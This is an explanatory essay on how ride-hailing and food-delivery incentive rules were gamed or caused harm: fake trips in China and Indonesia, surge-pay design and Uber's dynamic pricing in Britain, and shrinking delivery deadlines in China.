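Drivers who log off to raise the price really are unavailable to passengers, but some drivers went further and made up passengers.

Uber invested $1.1 billion in 2015 to win customers in China, according to a leaked memo cited by Fortune (2015). Some driver bonuses depended on the number of rides and others on the fare, and a bonus could reach three times the fare. Uber wanted drivers and riders who would keep using the service, but it paid for trips that its software recorded as complete, and one person with two accounts could act as both driver and passenger.

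Drivers could also hire someone to play the passenger. Macau Daily Times' *One driver explains how he's helping rip off Uber* (2015), a reprinted Bloomberg story, describes professional bookers who requested fake rides for a fee of about $1.60, or 10 yuan. The booker paid Uber the fare and the driver paid it back. If F is the fare, c the share that Uber keeps, B the bonus and k the booker's fee, the driver's gain is

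B − cF − k.

If Uber keeps 20 percent of a 20-yuan fare and pays a bonus of three times the fare, the driver gains 60 − 4 − 10 = 46 yuan without carrying anyone. If a new-customer coupon covers the fare, Uber pays that too.

Bonuses with a threshold made a single fake trip even more valuable. According to one account in Quartz's *Fake drivers and passengers are boosting Uber's growth in China*, Uber paid 300 yuan for every 30 trips and 400 for every 40. That is an average of 10 yuan a trip, but a driver with 29 trips would gain the whole 300 yuan from one more.

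*Phantom rides leave Uber drivers in a quandary* (China Daily, 2015) describes a new driver, Wang Xiangyu, who earned two bonuses from a single journey. Wang accepted a fake Uber passenger while carrying a real one for Didi Kuaidi (now DiDi), which was offering a subsidy of twice the fare.

Nobody outside Uber could say how common this was, and Bloomberg found no reliable estimates. In July 2015 several Chinese media reports put the share of fake trips at 30 to 40 percent of Uber's one million daily bookings in the country. Uber put it at about 3 percent, based on its own detection system, though a month earlier it had told Bloomberg only that the figure was below 10 percent. Because a detection system counts only the fakes it catches, 3 percent is better read as a minimum. The basis of the media estimate is unclear, and Zhang Xu, an analyst at the consultancy Analysys International, said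 that it was difficult to separate fake passengers from real ones.

Even by Uber's figure, there would be 30,000 fake orders a day. China Daily put the resulting loss at more than 2.7 million yuan a day. That is about 90 yuan per fake trip, though Uber had by then cut its bonus from 50 to 30 yuan a trip. Uber also told investors it had almost one million trips a day, which Zhang called "definitely exaggerated" because the count could include fake trips.

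### Fake orders and honest drivers in Indonesia

In Indonesia, the ride-hailing companies Gojek and Grab also paid bonuses on conditions that drivers could fake. According to the South China Morning Post's *Who pays when Indonesian ride-sharing fraud goes full throttle?*, Gojek's motorcycle drivers in 2018 had to complete at least 60 percent of their bookings to receive the top daily bonus of 200,000 rupiah, about $14. Grab's drivers had to keep their cancellation rate below 10 percent. These conditions were meant to stop drivers from abandoning passengers, but drivers could meet them, and raise their trip counts, by placing orders through fake customer accounts and falsifying their phones' locations so that the trips appeared to take place.

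Some groups did this on a large scale. The Jakarta Post (2018) reported the arrest of 12 people, ten of them registered Grab drivers, over fake orders that allegedly cost the company 600 million rupiah ($44,700) in three months. A year later, police arrested four people suspected of running up to 30 fake Gojek accounts each. Each suspect could make 10 million rupiah a day, according to The Jakarta Post's *Ride-hailing app drivers caught faking orders, earning Rp 10 million per day* (2019). That is 50 times Gojek's top daily bonus for a motorcycle driver.

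The fake orders also reached honest drivers. Ignasius Yoesrandewanto, a Gojek driver in Jakarta, once received a request to deliver a locomotive by scooter. Yoesrandewanto got two or three fake orders a day and had to cancel them, which lowered the completion rate used to calculate the bonus. Grab (2018) describes how fraudsters on its own platform would place an order, see that it had gone to an honest driver and cancel within 30 seconds. The damage to completion rates is better documented than Grab's claim, in another statement, that every fake order means one less ride for an honest driver, which is harder to accept because an invented order does not use up a real passenger.

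Estimates of fraud in Indonesia vary as much as those in China. Grab's market research suggested that up to 20 percent of rides in the country "could be impacted by fraud if left unchecked". The *South China Morning Post* turned this into a claim that up to 20 percent of all rides in Southeast Asia were fake. A study by the consultancy Spire estimated that almost 30 percent of Gojek's rides and 5 percent of Grab's were fake. Yap noted in *Marketing Magazine* that the study drew on only 40 drivers and 280 users, and Gojek rejected its conclusions.

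A survey of drivers by the Institute for Development of Economics and Finance, an Indonesian research organization, found that 61 percent knew another driver who had committed fraud and more than 80 percent received fake orders at least weekly. This is good evidence that the problem was widespread, but it doesn't show what share of trips were fraudulent, since many drivers may know the same cheat and one fraudster can send fake orders to dozens of people.

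As at Reagan, the cheating followed pay cuts. BINUS Business School's *Fictional Order in Indonesian Ride Hailing Services* places the fake orders after the companies lowered their rates, removed minimum payments and began scoring drivers' performance.

### Catching drivers or changing the rule

A platform can try to catch cheating or make it unprofitable. Invented trips are easier to catch than deceptive log-offs, because a trip without a passenger is false whatever the driver intended, while a driver may log off for an ordinary reason such as dinner.

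How well a ban deters cheating depends on how much money the driver would lose. If a fake trip earns 46 yuan and a ban would cost 4,600 yuan in lost income, cheating stops paying once Uber catches about one fake trip in a hundred. If the driver can buy a new account and lose only 460 yuan, Uber has to catch one in ten. Driver accounts were for sale online in China, which weakened permanent bans. Still, a Shanghai driver told Bloomberg that Uber had barred dozens of colleagues in the previous month, and had begun to think the risk was no longer worth it.

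In Indonesia, Grab built software to spot false locations, paid drivers for tips and cut off tens of thousands of fictitious accounts, as Coconuts' *Grab fires tens of thousands of drivers in Indonesia over fraudulent activities* reports. It also added a feature that blocked drivers until they deleted any location-faking apps, according to Tempo's *Grab Indonesia Launches `Anti Tuyul` Feature*. In June 2018 Grab announced that fraud had fallen 80 percent since 2017. This is the company's own figure, and detected fraud can also fall because the remaining cheats have become better at hiding. Gojek penalized hundreds of thousands of drivers and customers in the first half of 2018. In July 2019 it was still threatening to prosecute drivers for false locations and fake orders, The Jakarta Post (2019) reported.

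An American case suggests how long this kind of fraud can go undetected. Federal prosecutors allege in *Two Individuals Charged in Multi-Million Dollar Scheme to Defraud Rideshare Customers* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of New York) that two men sold hacked phones and apps that let more than 800 drivers falsify their locations. The scheme allegedly ran for nearly six years and earned the drivers over $40 million in surge fees and higher fares, according to CBS News' *2 charged in "Screwber" app scheme*. That is about $50,000 a driver. Prosecutors would still have to prove the charges in court.

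Lowering the bonus makes fake trips less profitable. On the 20-yuan trip, Uber's reduction of the bonus from 50 to 30 yuan would lower the gain from a fake from 36 yuan to 16, so cheating would still pay. Cheating would lose money only if the bonus fell below 14 yuan, the sum of Uber's commission and the booker's fee, but a bonus that small might not attract many new drivers. Didi Kuaidi told Bloomberg that it had "almost no false bookings", partly because its incentives were much lower than other companies'. It could better afford low incentives because it had 78 percent of the market, while Uber had 11. Its claim is also doubtful, because Wang's Didi trip carried a subsidy of twice the fare and Motherboard later found drivers faking rides at both companies.

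Grab stopped counting cancellations against a driver's completion rate if they happened within 30 seconds or if the passenger never appeared. This protected honest drivers from other people's fake orders, but drivers could still be rewarded for completing fake trips.

Uber responded to coordinated log-offs at Reagan National Airport by capping the surge. In the June 2019 data the spikes continued, all at the same height. Schröder and colleagues warn that a cap is not an effective response and can even encourage log-offs where riders are sensitive to price. Because a small surcharge drives away few customers, a driver who goes offline is less likely to come back and find no passenger. They suggest shared rides, which reduce the number of cars needed, and better public transport, which gives riders an alternative when prices rise.

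Yu and colleagues propose a price floor. If the price can't fall very far, drivers have less reason to go offline and wait for it to recover. Their rule of thumb is to set the floor at the price where demand would be twice its level in the best steady state. This is below the normal price, so riders would pay more only when the platform would otherwise have cut fares sharply. The model assumes a steady flow of passengers and fully informed drivers, which a real airport doesn't have.

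Other remedies reward drivers for staying online or freeze the price for a period, so that drivers gain nothing immediately by suddenly going offline. Wang and Fielbaum (2026), in *When Disclosure Is Compulsory*, attribute these remedies to Tripathy and colleagues. Platforms can also pay surge as a fixed amount instead of a multiple of the fare, but that mainly addresses which trips drivers accept. Platforms, too, can distort the count of available drivers by locking drivers out of the app.

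Keeping the rule secret will become harder in Europe, because a European Union directive that member states must put into national law by December 2026 requires platforms to tell workers the main parameters of their automated decisions. Wang and Fielbaum simulated the effect on 500 drivers in Manhattan, each represented by a language model told to maximize that driver's income. The platform offered idle drivers money to move to busier areas. When the simulated drivers could read the rule behind the offers, the share of offers they declined fell from about 80 percent to 25 percent. Disclosure cost the platform 3.7 percent of its profit when the rule reacted to requests the platform had just lost, and nothing when the rule forecast demand. But the simulation did not test disclosure of a surge formula, and its drivers could not remember earlier rounds, whereas drivers in an airport lot use such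 memories to decide whom to trust.

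## Surge pay that rewarded drivers for declining short trips

Drivers at Reagan National had to log off together to push up the surge, but a driver working alone could also profit from surge by accepting some requests and declining others. Uber let drivers decline requests without penalty, although its guidelines forbade choosing passengers by destination.

Ride-hailing platforms historically paid surge as a multiplier. If a driver's map showed "1.6x" over a neighbourhood, the ordinary fare for any trip starting there rose by 60 percent. The extra pay from this multiplicative surge grows with the length of the trip. With additive surge, the map shows a sum such as $7.80, which the driver receives on top of the ordinary fare whether the trip takes ten minutes or forty.

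The platform is meant to find a driver for every rider who accepts the price, especially when cars are scarce. Under the multiplier, drivers' surge pay increased with the time and distance of the trip. A rider going six blocks in the rain needs a car as much as one going to the airport, but the driver earned far more from the airport trip.

In *Driver Surge Pricing*, Garg and Nazerzadeh (2021) worked out which trips a driver should refuse under each scheme. The paper presents the theory that informed Uber's move to additive surge. Nazerzadeh worked at both the University of Southern California and Uber, and Uber's driver-pricing team supported the research. *Management Science* published the final version.

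### What a driver earns per hour

A rule is incentive compatible if participants do best for themselves by behaving as the designer intends. For driver pay, this means that a driver who cares only about money and knows the length of each trip in advance would still accept every trip.

The analysis begins with one driver in a city where conditions never change. Requests reach the driver at random, at a rate of λ per hour, whenever the driver is free. The driver chooses a set of trip lengths to accept, σ. Let W(σ) be the average pay for an accepted trip and T(σ) the average time from the end of one trip to the end of the next. The driver's earnings rate is

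R = W(σ) / T(σ).

The time T(σ) is the wait for an acceptable request plus the trip itself. If F(σ) is the share of requests the driver accepts, the average wait is 1/(λF(σ)), so a driver who accepts only the better trips waits longer for each one.

Suppose an available driver gets a request every five minutes on average, and half the requests are for 10-minute trips and half for 60-minute trips. Every trip pays 50 cents a minute. A driver who accepts every request earns an average of $17.50 every 40 minutes, or $26.25 an hour. A driver who accepts only the long trips earns $30 every 70 minutes, or $25.71 an hour. The selective driver earns less because long trips pay no more per minute and refusing short ones means waiting longer between trips.

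Garg and Nazerzadeh prove this in general. When conditions are constant, a driver does best by accepting every trip that pays more per minute than some cut-off. If pay is proportional to length, every trip pays the same per minute, so the driver should take them all. Adding a fixed supplement makes short trips pay more per minute than long ones, but the driver should still take every trip as long as the supplement is no larger than what the driver would earn, at the ordinary rate, in the time it takes for the next request to arrive. In the example, that limit is $2.50.

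### When the surge may end

The result changes in the fuller model, where the city switches at random between ordinary and surge conditions. Each trip pays the rate in force when it began, even if the surge ends during the trip. A long trip that starts during a surge therefore earns the high rate throughout. A short one uses up part of the surge and may end just after the surge does, when the next trip would pay only the ordinary rate.

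Theorem 2 of the paper shows that a driver's best response to multiplicative pay during a surge is to decline trips shorter than some cut-off. In ordinary conditions, the driver declines trips longer than a different cut-off, because a long trip could last through the next surge. Sometimes the cut-offs are so extreme that the driver accepts every trip, but the theorem shows that under some conditions the driver earns more by declining some. One anonymous driver quoted in the paper disliked short trips most "in a waning surge zone".

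The invented driver now faces surges that begin after an hour of ordinary conditions, on average, and last 15 minutes. (Garg and Nazerzadeh use these rates, and the rate of requests, for illustration.) Multiplicative surge doubles the pay to $1 a minute. Additive surge keeps it at 50 cents and adds $17.50 to every surge trip, which costs the platform the same overall because the average trip lasts 35 minutes. A driver who accepts every request averages $31.50 an hour under either scheme.

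A fair comparison of the two trips includes what the driver earns in the 50 minutes left after the short one, which is $26.25 at the average rate. A driver who becomes free during a surge can also expect to earn $14.63 more afterward than one who becomes free when the surge is over. The surge is on at the end of a 10-minute trip 55 percent of the time, and at the end of a 60-minute trip 21 percent of the time.

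| Choice during a surge | Pay for the trip | Rest of the hour | Value of a surge that may still be on | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-minute trip, multiplicative | $10.00 | $26.25 | $8.01 | $44.26 |
| 60-minute trip, multiplicative | $60.00 | $0 | $3.01 | $63.01 |
| 10-minute trip, additive | $22.50 | $26.25 | $8.01 | $56.76 |
| 60-minute trip, additive | $47.50 | $0 | $3.01 | $50.51 |
| Decline and wait, either scheme | $0 | $31.50 | $14.63 | $46.13 |

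Under multiplicative surge, accepting the short trip is worth $1.87 less to the driver than declining it and waiting. Additive surge makes accepting either trip worth more than waiting.

Declining short trips raises a driver's earnings only modestly here. A driver who always declined short surge trips would average $31.86 an hour under multiplicative surge, 36 cents more than a driver who accepted every trip. If surge tripled the ordinary rate, the gain would be 83 cents an hour. Under additive surge at the original level, declining short surge trips would cost the driver about $2 an hour.

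### Who pays for a refusal

When a driver declines a short trip, the request goes to another driver. Drivers who accept every request therefore get more than their share of short trips, and part of what choosy drivers gain comes out of the earnings of those who accept everything.

When drivers decline short trips, the riders who request them wait longer. If half of the free drivers decline, a short request has to be offered to two drivers on average, and one in eight is refused by the first three. Each refusal takes time, and the next driver is usually farther away. During a shortage, the longer pickups can help start a wild goose chase, in which drivers spend so much time reaching riders that fewer are free and pickups become longer still.

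Platforms often hid the destination until pickup, but some drivers phoned ahead to ask for it or cancelled at the kerb. Cancelling at the kerb wastes more of the rider's time than declining the request at once. By January 2020, Uber was showing drivers in California the destination and a pay estimate with each request. Drivers could then easily pick out the trips worth refusing, so good pay rules became more important.

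Platforms often did not pay drivers for the drive to the passenger, which also made short trips less attractive. The theoretical model leaves out this drawback because it counts that drive as part of the paid trip. In Novara Media's *With Uber Paying Peanuts, Exploited Drivers Are Cancelling Rides*, Rema Diallo, a British driver and organizer, describes never taking £3 or £4 jobs because reaching the passenger could take 10 to 15 unpaid minutes.

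### A price that makes every trip worth taking

Garg and Nazerzadeh's solution is to pay drivers for what they give up by accepting. For a surge trip of length τ, the pay has the form

w(τ) = mτ + z × q(τ),

where m is a rate per unit of time, z is a sum of money and q(τ) is the probability that the surge is over when the trip ends. The first part pays for the driver's time. The second part grows with the risk of missing the rest of the surge. If surges begin at rate a and end at rate b, then

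q(τ) = b/(a + b) × (1 − e^(−(a + b)τ)).

In the example, q is 45 percent for a 10-minute trip, 73 percent for a half-hour trip and 79 percent for an hour-long trip. It levels off because the surge has probably ended after half an hour. The second part is therefore close to a fixed sum for all but the shortest trips, which makes additive surge a good approximation. Additive surge is also simple enough to show on a map, and drivers can check that they received it.

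Additive surge only approximates the exact formula. It pays just the ordinary rate for each extra minute, so it overpays short trips and underpays long ones by comparison. Uber adjusts the payment for very long trips. In some conditions, a fixed supplement makes short trips attractive but leaves medium-length ones worth declining. Multiplicative pay works better if a surge will last all day, because the driver doesn't have to worry about it ending.

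Garg and Nazerzadeh calculated, for a range of conditions, whether additive and multiplicative surge would each make drivers accept every surge trip. They consider a typical surge to be short and to pay between 1.1 and 3 times the ordinary rate, with a driver receiving several requests but completing only one or two trips. Additive surge achieved this acceptance in much more of the typical range than multiplicative surge.

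Pay for ordinary trips is harder to fix. Long ones have to pay more per minute than short ones, to make up for the surges a driver might miss. If surge is lucrative enough, no pay rule for ordinary trips will keep drivers from declining them to wait for the next surge.

The model also leaves out geography, so it ignores where a trip ends. Garg and Nazerzadeh suggest that a separate payment based on the destination could account for this, but they do not develop the idea. Their model follows a single driver and takes the pattern of surges as given, so it cannot show how surges would change if every driver responded to the new rule.

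### Half a million trips in Austin

They tested the theory on trip records published by RideAustin, a nonprofit ride-hailing service in Texas. They used 503,383 trips by 3,811 drivers between February 16 and April 10, 2017. RideAustin paid drivers multiplicative surge, which applied to about 30 percent of trips.

They first worked out the platform's fare formula from the records. Then they recalculated every fare with additive surge, keeping the total paid at each surge level the same. Finally, they paired the driver on each trip with another driver who seemed to be free nearby at the time, and compared what the two earned over the next 90 minutes. If the driver who took the trip earned less, that driver would probably have done better to refuse it.

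Under the multiplier, only long trips became more valuable as surge rose. Even at high surge, drivers would often have earned more by refusing a short trip (one below the median length). With additive surge, both short and long trips became more valuable as surge rose. Switching to additive surge made short trips worth about $15 an hour more to drivers at high surge. It also slightly reduced the standard deviation of hourly earnings across shifts, from $16.97 to $15.83, while the mean stayed at about $32.

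This test includes several things the theory omits, such as real locations, many levels of surge and unpaid pickups, which took up about 30 percent of the time on each job. But it recalculates past fares, so it assumes that drivers would have behaved the same way under the new scheme. The records contain only completed trips, so they do not show how often drivers refused. The driver used for comparison may not have been a perfect match, though any error should affect both schemes alike.

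When Garg and Nazerzadeh reversed the surge levels in the data, so that high surge became the normal condition, neither scheme balanced short and long trips well, and drivers would have earned more by declining most low-surge trips. Additive surge therefore fixes the problem when surges are short and occasional, as they mostly were at RideAustin.

Uber combined the new formula with a condition that discouraged refusals. According to Uber's *Improved Surge puts you in control*, a driver who reaches a surge area receives the extra amount on the next trip, wherever it starts, but only by staying online and accepting the next request, so a driver who declines a short trip loses the extra amount. This condition makes it hard to attribute a fall in refusals to additive surge itself, and Garg and Nazerzadeh do not report the number of refusals at Uber before and after the change.

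### From a surge supplement to a price for each trip

According to the same Uber page, the driver may earn more on some trips while the rider pays the same fare, and on others the rider may pay more while the driver's earnings stay the same. Garg and Nazerzadeh also assume that the platform sets rider prices and driver pay independently for each trip, but in their model it passes on roughly the same share of rider revenue to drivers at each surge level.

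In California, Uber changed surge pay and its own fee at the same time. Uber's *Upcoming changes to the driver app* shows surge changing from a multiplier to a dollar amount on the map, and Uber's fee changing from 25 percent of the fare to whatever is left after the driver's pay. Drivers would still earn a base amount plus time, distance and surge.

Uber could have made either of these changes without the other. It could have charged riders a fixed surge fee and taken 25 percent of it, or kept the multiplier and let its own share vary. So the introduction of additive surge is not evidence that it caused later changes in drivers' pay. According to Uber's *How surge works*, drivers in some cities may still see a multiplier, while those in others may see an added amount or a single fare that includes the surge.

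The single fare, which Uber calls an upfront fare, is a larger change. According to Uber's *Upfront Fares*, it can reflect the time to pickup and demand at the destination. Additive surge does not solve the problem of long pickups or drop-offs in empty suburbs, but drivers have less reason to refuse these trips if the fare includes extra pay for them. In principle, a price set for each trip could come closer to incentive compatibility than any surge supplement shown on a map.

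With upfront fares, however, drivers can no longer check their pay. In The Markup's *Secretive Algorithm Will Now Determine Uber Driver Pay in Many Cities* (2022), Amos Toh of Human Rights Watch called the secrecy the real problem, "because it makes it impossible to verify". Under additive surge, a driver could compare a payment with the sum on the map, but upfront fares have no published formula to check against.

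Prices can also vary from driver to driver. Uber's chief executive, quoted by Binns and colleagues, told investors in February 2024 that the company was moving beyond pricing by time and distance towards setting a price for every trip, and towards targeting different trips to different drivers based on their preferences and behaviour. The chief executive described the aim as "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver".

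### What British drivers' records show

The best public evidence on the results comes from the Oxford-led study by Binns and colleagues, who worked with Worker Info Exchange, a nonprofit that helps platform workers get their data. The study uses records from 258 British drivers, covering 2016 to 2024, to compare the years before and after February 2023, when Uber introduced what it calls dynamic pricing in London.

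Uber's median cut rose from a fixed 25 percent to 29 percent, but the mean was still 25 percent, partly because Uber paid the driver more than the passenger paid on some trips. Only 46 percent of drivers kept an average of 75 percent or more of what their passengers paid.

Uber has said that its cut remained stable. This is true of the mean cut per trip, but the mean counts every trip equally, and Uber took larger shares of the more expensive ones. If Uber takes 10 percent of a £10 fare and 40 percent of a £40 fare, its mean cut is 25 percent, but it keeps £17 of the £50, or 34 percent. Binns and colleagues found that Uber's revenue per hour of driving, after paying the driver, rose by 38 percent between 2020–22 and 2023–24, from £8.47 to £11.70. They do not say these figures are adjusted for inflation, which was high over that period, so the real increase was probably smaller.

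Drivers' hourly pay depends on which hours count. An employment tribunal, later upheld by the Supreme Court, counted all the time a driver is logged in and available. Uber counts only the time spent driving to a passenger or carrying one. After inflation, and before costs such as fuel and insurance, average pay changed as follows:

| Hours counted | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
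| All time logged in and available | £22.20 | £19.06 | −14% |
| Driving to or carrying a passenger | £37.01 | £35.91 | −3% |

Dividing one figure by the other gives a rough estimate of the share of logged-in time that drivers spent on jobs, which fell from about 60 percent to 53 percent. Most of the drop in hourly pay therefore came from longer waits between jobs, and only a small part from lower pay during jobs. Waits can lengthen when a platform recruits more drivers, whatever its pay formula, and drivers who took part in the research blamed heavy recruitment. But Uber does not pay for waiting time, so extra drivers cost it little. Pay floors such as New York's try to address this problem.

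Among the 114 drivers with records for every month of both years, 93 earned less per hour after the change and 21 earned more. The average for all 114 fell from £18.52 to £17.07 per hour. The paper does not say whether these figures are adjusted for inflation, so they can't be compared directly with those for the whole sample.

Binns and colleagues also tested whether experience still helped drivers to predict their pay. They trained a statistical model on one year's trips, using more than 60 details such as distance and time of day, and used it to predict the next year's pay. The model trained on 2022 trips predicted 2023 pay far worse than guessing the average would have. But the model trained on 2023 trips predicted 2024 pay about as well as the models for earlier pairs of years had done. Dynamic pricing seems to have made drivers' old knowledge obsolete without making pay random, though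 a single driver has much less information than a model trained on many drivers' records.

In the records, drivers whose hourly pay held steady or rose also tended to accept a larger share of requests than those whose pay fell, though the difference was not large. Drivers could gain by being selective under multiplicative surge, but selective drivers in this sample did not do visibly better, perhaps because declining trips no longer raises earnings, or because drivers who receive good offers have less reason to decline. Some drivers suspected that Uber sent them less work after they declined a trip.

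*The human price of dynamic pay*, Sharp's report for the Trades Union Congress (Britain's federation of unions), describes the same pressure through interviews. Khurram, a London driver, felt forced to accept nearly every job, including a 31-mile round trip to Heathrow for £22, because he thought "if I won't accept it, someone else will". Another driver, Mehmet, had about six seconds to decide on each offer. The report campaigns for an end to dynamic pay and draws on only 11 workers, so it shows how the system can feel to drivers but not how many feel that way.

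An Uber spokesperson, quoted in TaxiPoint's *Uber rejects University of Oxford study* (2025), says that the company does "not recognise the figures" in the Oxford findings. The spokesperson adds that British drivers earned more than £1 billion between January and March 2025, up on the year before, and that each driver gets a weekly breakdown of what they and Uber received. Total earnings can rise while hourly pay falls if more drivers work or each works longer. The weekly breakdown makes pay more transparent, but it does not show Uber's cut of each trip.

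The study's volunteers had signed up with a campaigning organization and may have had more trouble with Uber than most of the roughly 100,000 drivers in the country. Demand, traffic and the number of drivers also changed over the same period, and Binns and colleagues write that they cannot isolate the effect of dynamic pricing on pay or waiting. The University of Oxford's press release, *New Oxford research reveals Uber’s algorithmic pricing leaves drivers and passengers worse* (2025), is less careful and states that dynamic pricing "has led to" higher fares and lower earnings.

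In the United States, the business scholar Len Sherman estimated from commercial data that Uber's share of fares had reached 40 percent by the third quarter of 2023. Uber called his findings on its share "wildly and historically misleading", according to the San Francisco Public Press article *Drivers Protest Uber's Black Box Fare System*.

The newest estimates come from a lawsuit that Worker Info Exchange International has brought against Uber in Amsterdam on behalf of drivers in seven European countries (Richardson, 2026, *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay*). The claimant commissioned the consultancy Oxera, which estimated from driver data that affected British drivers had lost an average of £5,300 a year since 2021 and that their real hourly pay had fallen by £3.44. For the Netherlands, the estimates were €7,500 a year since 2022 and €7.15 an hour. Oxera's British figures start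 two years before the London change that Binns and colleagues studied, so they also cover earlier changes in how Uber set fares. Oxera's estimates are also one side's evidence in a case whose outside funder could receive up to 25 percent of any compensation.

### A faulty objective or a profitable one

Multiplicative surge looks like a clear case of a misspecified objective. Uber wanted drivers to accept every trip, but its pay formula made some trips worth refusing. Uber did fix the formula, and it had its own reasons to do so because it lost rides when drivers refused them.

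Trip-by-trip pay is harder to classify because Uber has not published what its algorithm maximizes. If the goal is short waits for riders and high earnings for drivers, as its engineers have described, the Oxford findings suggest that the algorithm is failing drivers. If the goal is profit, Uber's larger cut of expensive fares and the ready supply of drivers waiting unpaid may be signs that the algorithm is working.

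An incentive-compatible pay rule can make every trip worth accepting and still leave drivers no better off overall than in their next-best job. In an appendix, Garg and Nazerzadeh model a profit-maximizing platform that must pay drivers at least what they could earn elsewhere, and in the solution it pays exactly that much. Cutting every payment by the same percentage doesn't change which trips drivers choose, so a platform can keep cutting until drivers would rather leave.

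The evidence does not show that Uber designed its system to lower drivers' pay. Uber's average cut did not change, some drivers gained, and hourly pay fell mostly because drivers spent more time waiting. Sharp argues that intent does not matter because dynamic pay shifts risk onto workers either way. That is a fair argument about who bears the harm, but the remedy still depends on the cause. A company will usually correct a formula that loses it money, but drivers need outside pressure to change a profitable one, such as a rival platform, a union or a law.

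Uber's records of what the algorithm optimizes and how the company chose those targets would do much to answer the question. Worker Info Exchange International, the claimant, says in *Has Uber’s dynamic pay cut into your livelihood?* that it is asking the Amsterdam court to make Uber show how it calculates pay.

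## Shrinking delivery times at Meituan and Ele.me

Food delivery riders in China have less choice over their work than ride-hailing drivers, who can turn down a trip that pays too little for the time it takes. The riders mostly use electric scooters and earn a fee per order. The platform's software sets a deadline for each delivery, and for years riders lost money when they missed it. *How Food Delivery Workers Shaped Chinese Algorithm Regulations* (Sheehan and Du, 2022) puts the combined market share of two apps, Meituan and Ele.me, at almost 98 percent.

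Both companies want food to arrive quickly and predictably at a low cost. They track this through delivery times and the share of late orders. If a rider runs a red light without crashing or getting caught, both numbers improve, but neither measures the risk.

Critics describe a feedback loop. The software sets a deadline, and a late delivery costs the rider money. Riders speed or ride against traffic to avoid this, so most orders arrive on time. The platform then has a record of fast deliveries, which seems to justify a shorter deadline. The evidence is good for every step except the last, for which it is thinner and mostly indirect.

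### What Renwu reported

Much of this evidence comes from *Delivery Riders, Trapped in the System*, a September 8, 2020 article in the Chinese magazine Renwu. Its reporters spent six months interviewing riders, station managers, police officers and sociologists, and used pseudonyms for the riders. Chuang (2020), a journal about China, published a full English translation.

Jin Zhuangzhuang managed a Meituan delivery station for three years and remembered three company notices demanding faster deliveries. The longest time allowed for a 3-kilometre order fell from 60 minutes in 2016 to 45 in 2017 and 38 in 2018. A Meituan rider in Chongqing saw the limit for similar distances drop from 50 minutes to 35. In October 2019, an Ele.me rider in Beijing got 30 minutes for a 2-kilometre order. The shortest limit until then had been 32.

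These are recollections, and the series from 60 to 38 minutes comes from one manager. Renwu also cites a 10-minute fall in the industry's average delivery time between 2016 and 2019. That average covers orders of every distance, so it can't confirm a 22-minute cut for 3-kilometre orders, but all the accounts describe times getting shorter.

The penalty for lateness depended on the type of rider. Crowdsourced riders, who choose their own orders, lost half the fee if they were even a minute late. Full-time riders belonged to a station and had to keep their late orders to about 3 percent. If a rider exceeded that, the station's rating could fall, which would reduce its cut of the delivery fees and its managers' pay. The platforms assessed all stations each year, and the bottom tenth in every region risked elimination. Supervisors at several levels therefore pressed late riders to speed up. One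 rider in Hunan worked through a storm until two in the morning, with food stacked on the scooter's footboard, and earned less than usual that month because so many of the orders were late.

Much of the time an order takes is outside the rider's control. Kitchens run behind and guards close the nearest entrance. At a large Beijing hospital, a rider named A Fei waited so long for a lift that the next six orders were late. Riders can make up this time only on the road. One rider in suburban Shanghai, who rode against the traffic on almost every order, told Renwu that it saved about five minutes. Another estimated that obeying every traffic law would halve a day's deliveries. Sun Ping, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, calls this rule-breaking an "inverse algorithm".

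In a survey of 2,569 people in Shanghai reported by Xinmin (2025), 91.5 percent had seen riders break traffic rules, most often by speeding. Of the respondents, 58.6 percent named riders' poor awareness of safety as a main cause, and 46.0 percent named the design of the platforms' systems. These opinions about causes come from people who do not see the riders' deadlines.

The app itself sometimes gave riders illegal routes. A rider in Guizhou gave Renwu a screenshot of a Meituan route that ran against the traffic for nearly 2 kilometres. A video blogger who tried the job for a few days found that the app gave walking directions, which ignore the direction of traffic, and based the delivery time on the same route. In that case, riders could have to break traffic rules to meet a deadline even if the software had learned nothing from earlier riders.

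Three percent of orders were late. A manager could not tell from that figure how many of the on-time deliveries had depended on a courier riding the wrong way down a street.

### Did fast riding shorten the deadlines?

Caixin's *Driven by Algorithms, Food Giants' Delivery Riders Win Small Reprieve* (2020) describes a "vicious cycle" in which riders race to meet a target that is then reduced the next time. An invented example shows what such a cycle requires. A delivery takes 36 minutes if the rider obeys the law and 28 minutes at the fastest. Because kitchens and lifts are unpredictable, riders aim to finish 3 minutes before the deadline, and they break the law only as much as they need to. Each month the software sets the deadline at the previous month's average delivery time plus 2 minutes.

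| Month | Deadline | Actual delivery time | Minutes saved by breaking rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 36 | 0 |
| 2 | 38 | 35 | 1 |
| 3 | 37 | 34 | 2 |
| 6 | 34 | 31 | 5 |
| 9 | 31 | 28 | 8 |
| 10 and after | 30 | 28 | 8 |

Although no order is ever late, the deadline ends up 6 minutes shorter than the time a rider needs to deliver while obeying traffic laws. The software's forecasts look accurate because riders hurry to meet them, an effect that machine-learning researchers call performative prediction.

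With an allowance of 4 minutes, the deadline in the same town stays at 40 minutes. If a manager cut it to 34, it would climb back by a minute a month. Deadlines keep shrinking only if the software's allowance is smaller than the margin riders leave themselves. Outsiders don't know either number for Meituan or Ele.me.

The best evidence that trips involving traffic violations entered the platforms' data is *对市十六届人大三次会议第0115号代表建议的答复* (2025), a May 2025 reply from the Shanghai Administration for Market Regulation to a member of the city's legislature. The letter responds to public concern that traffic violations kept shortening estimated delivery times. It reports that, under official guidance, platforms had removed orders with clearly too-short times and orders that involved traffic violations from the algorithm's samples.

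This means such orders had been in the samples. The letter doesn't give their number or explain how the software used them, so it doesn't show that they shortened anyone's deadline. It discusses Ele.me just before this passage but doesn't name the platforms that removed the orders.

Deadlines could also have fallen for other reasons. Jin's cuts were announced in company notices and were 15 minutes and then 7, so they look more like managers' decisions than a model's gradual drift. The two companies were competing on speed, and dispatch was improving. In 2017 Meituan's engineers wrote that an upgrade let four riders handle work that had taken five. Managers may have looked at records of fast deliveries before deciding on a cut, in which case fast deliveries still led to shorter deadlines, but through managers' decisions. It is reasonable to conclude that the records included illegal trips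 and that deadlines fell while riders were breaking the law to meet them. Nobody outside the companies has shown how much the illegal trips contributed to the cuts.

### What the accident figures leave out

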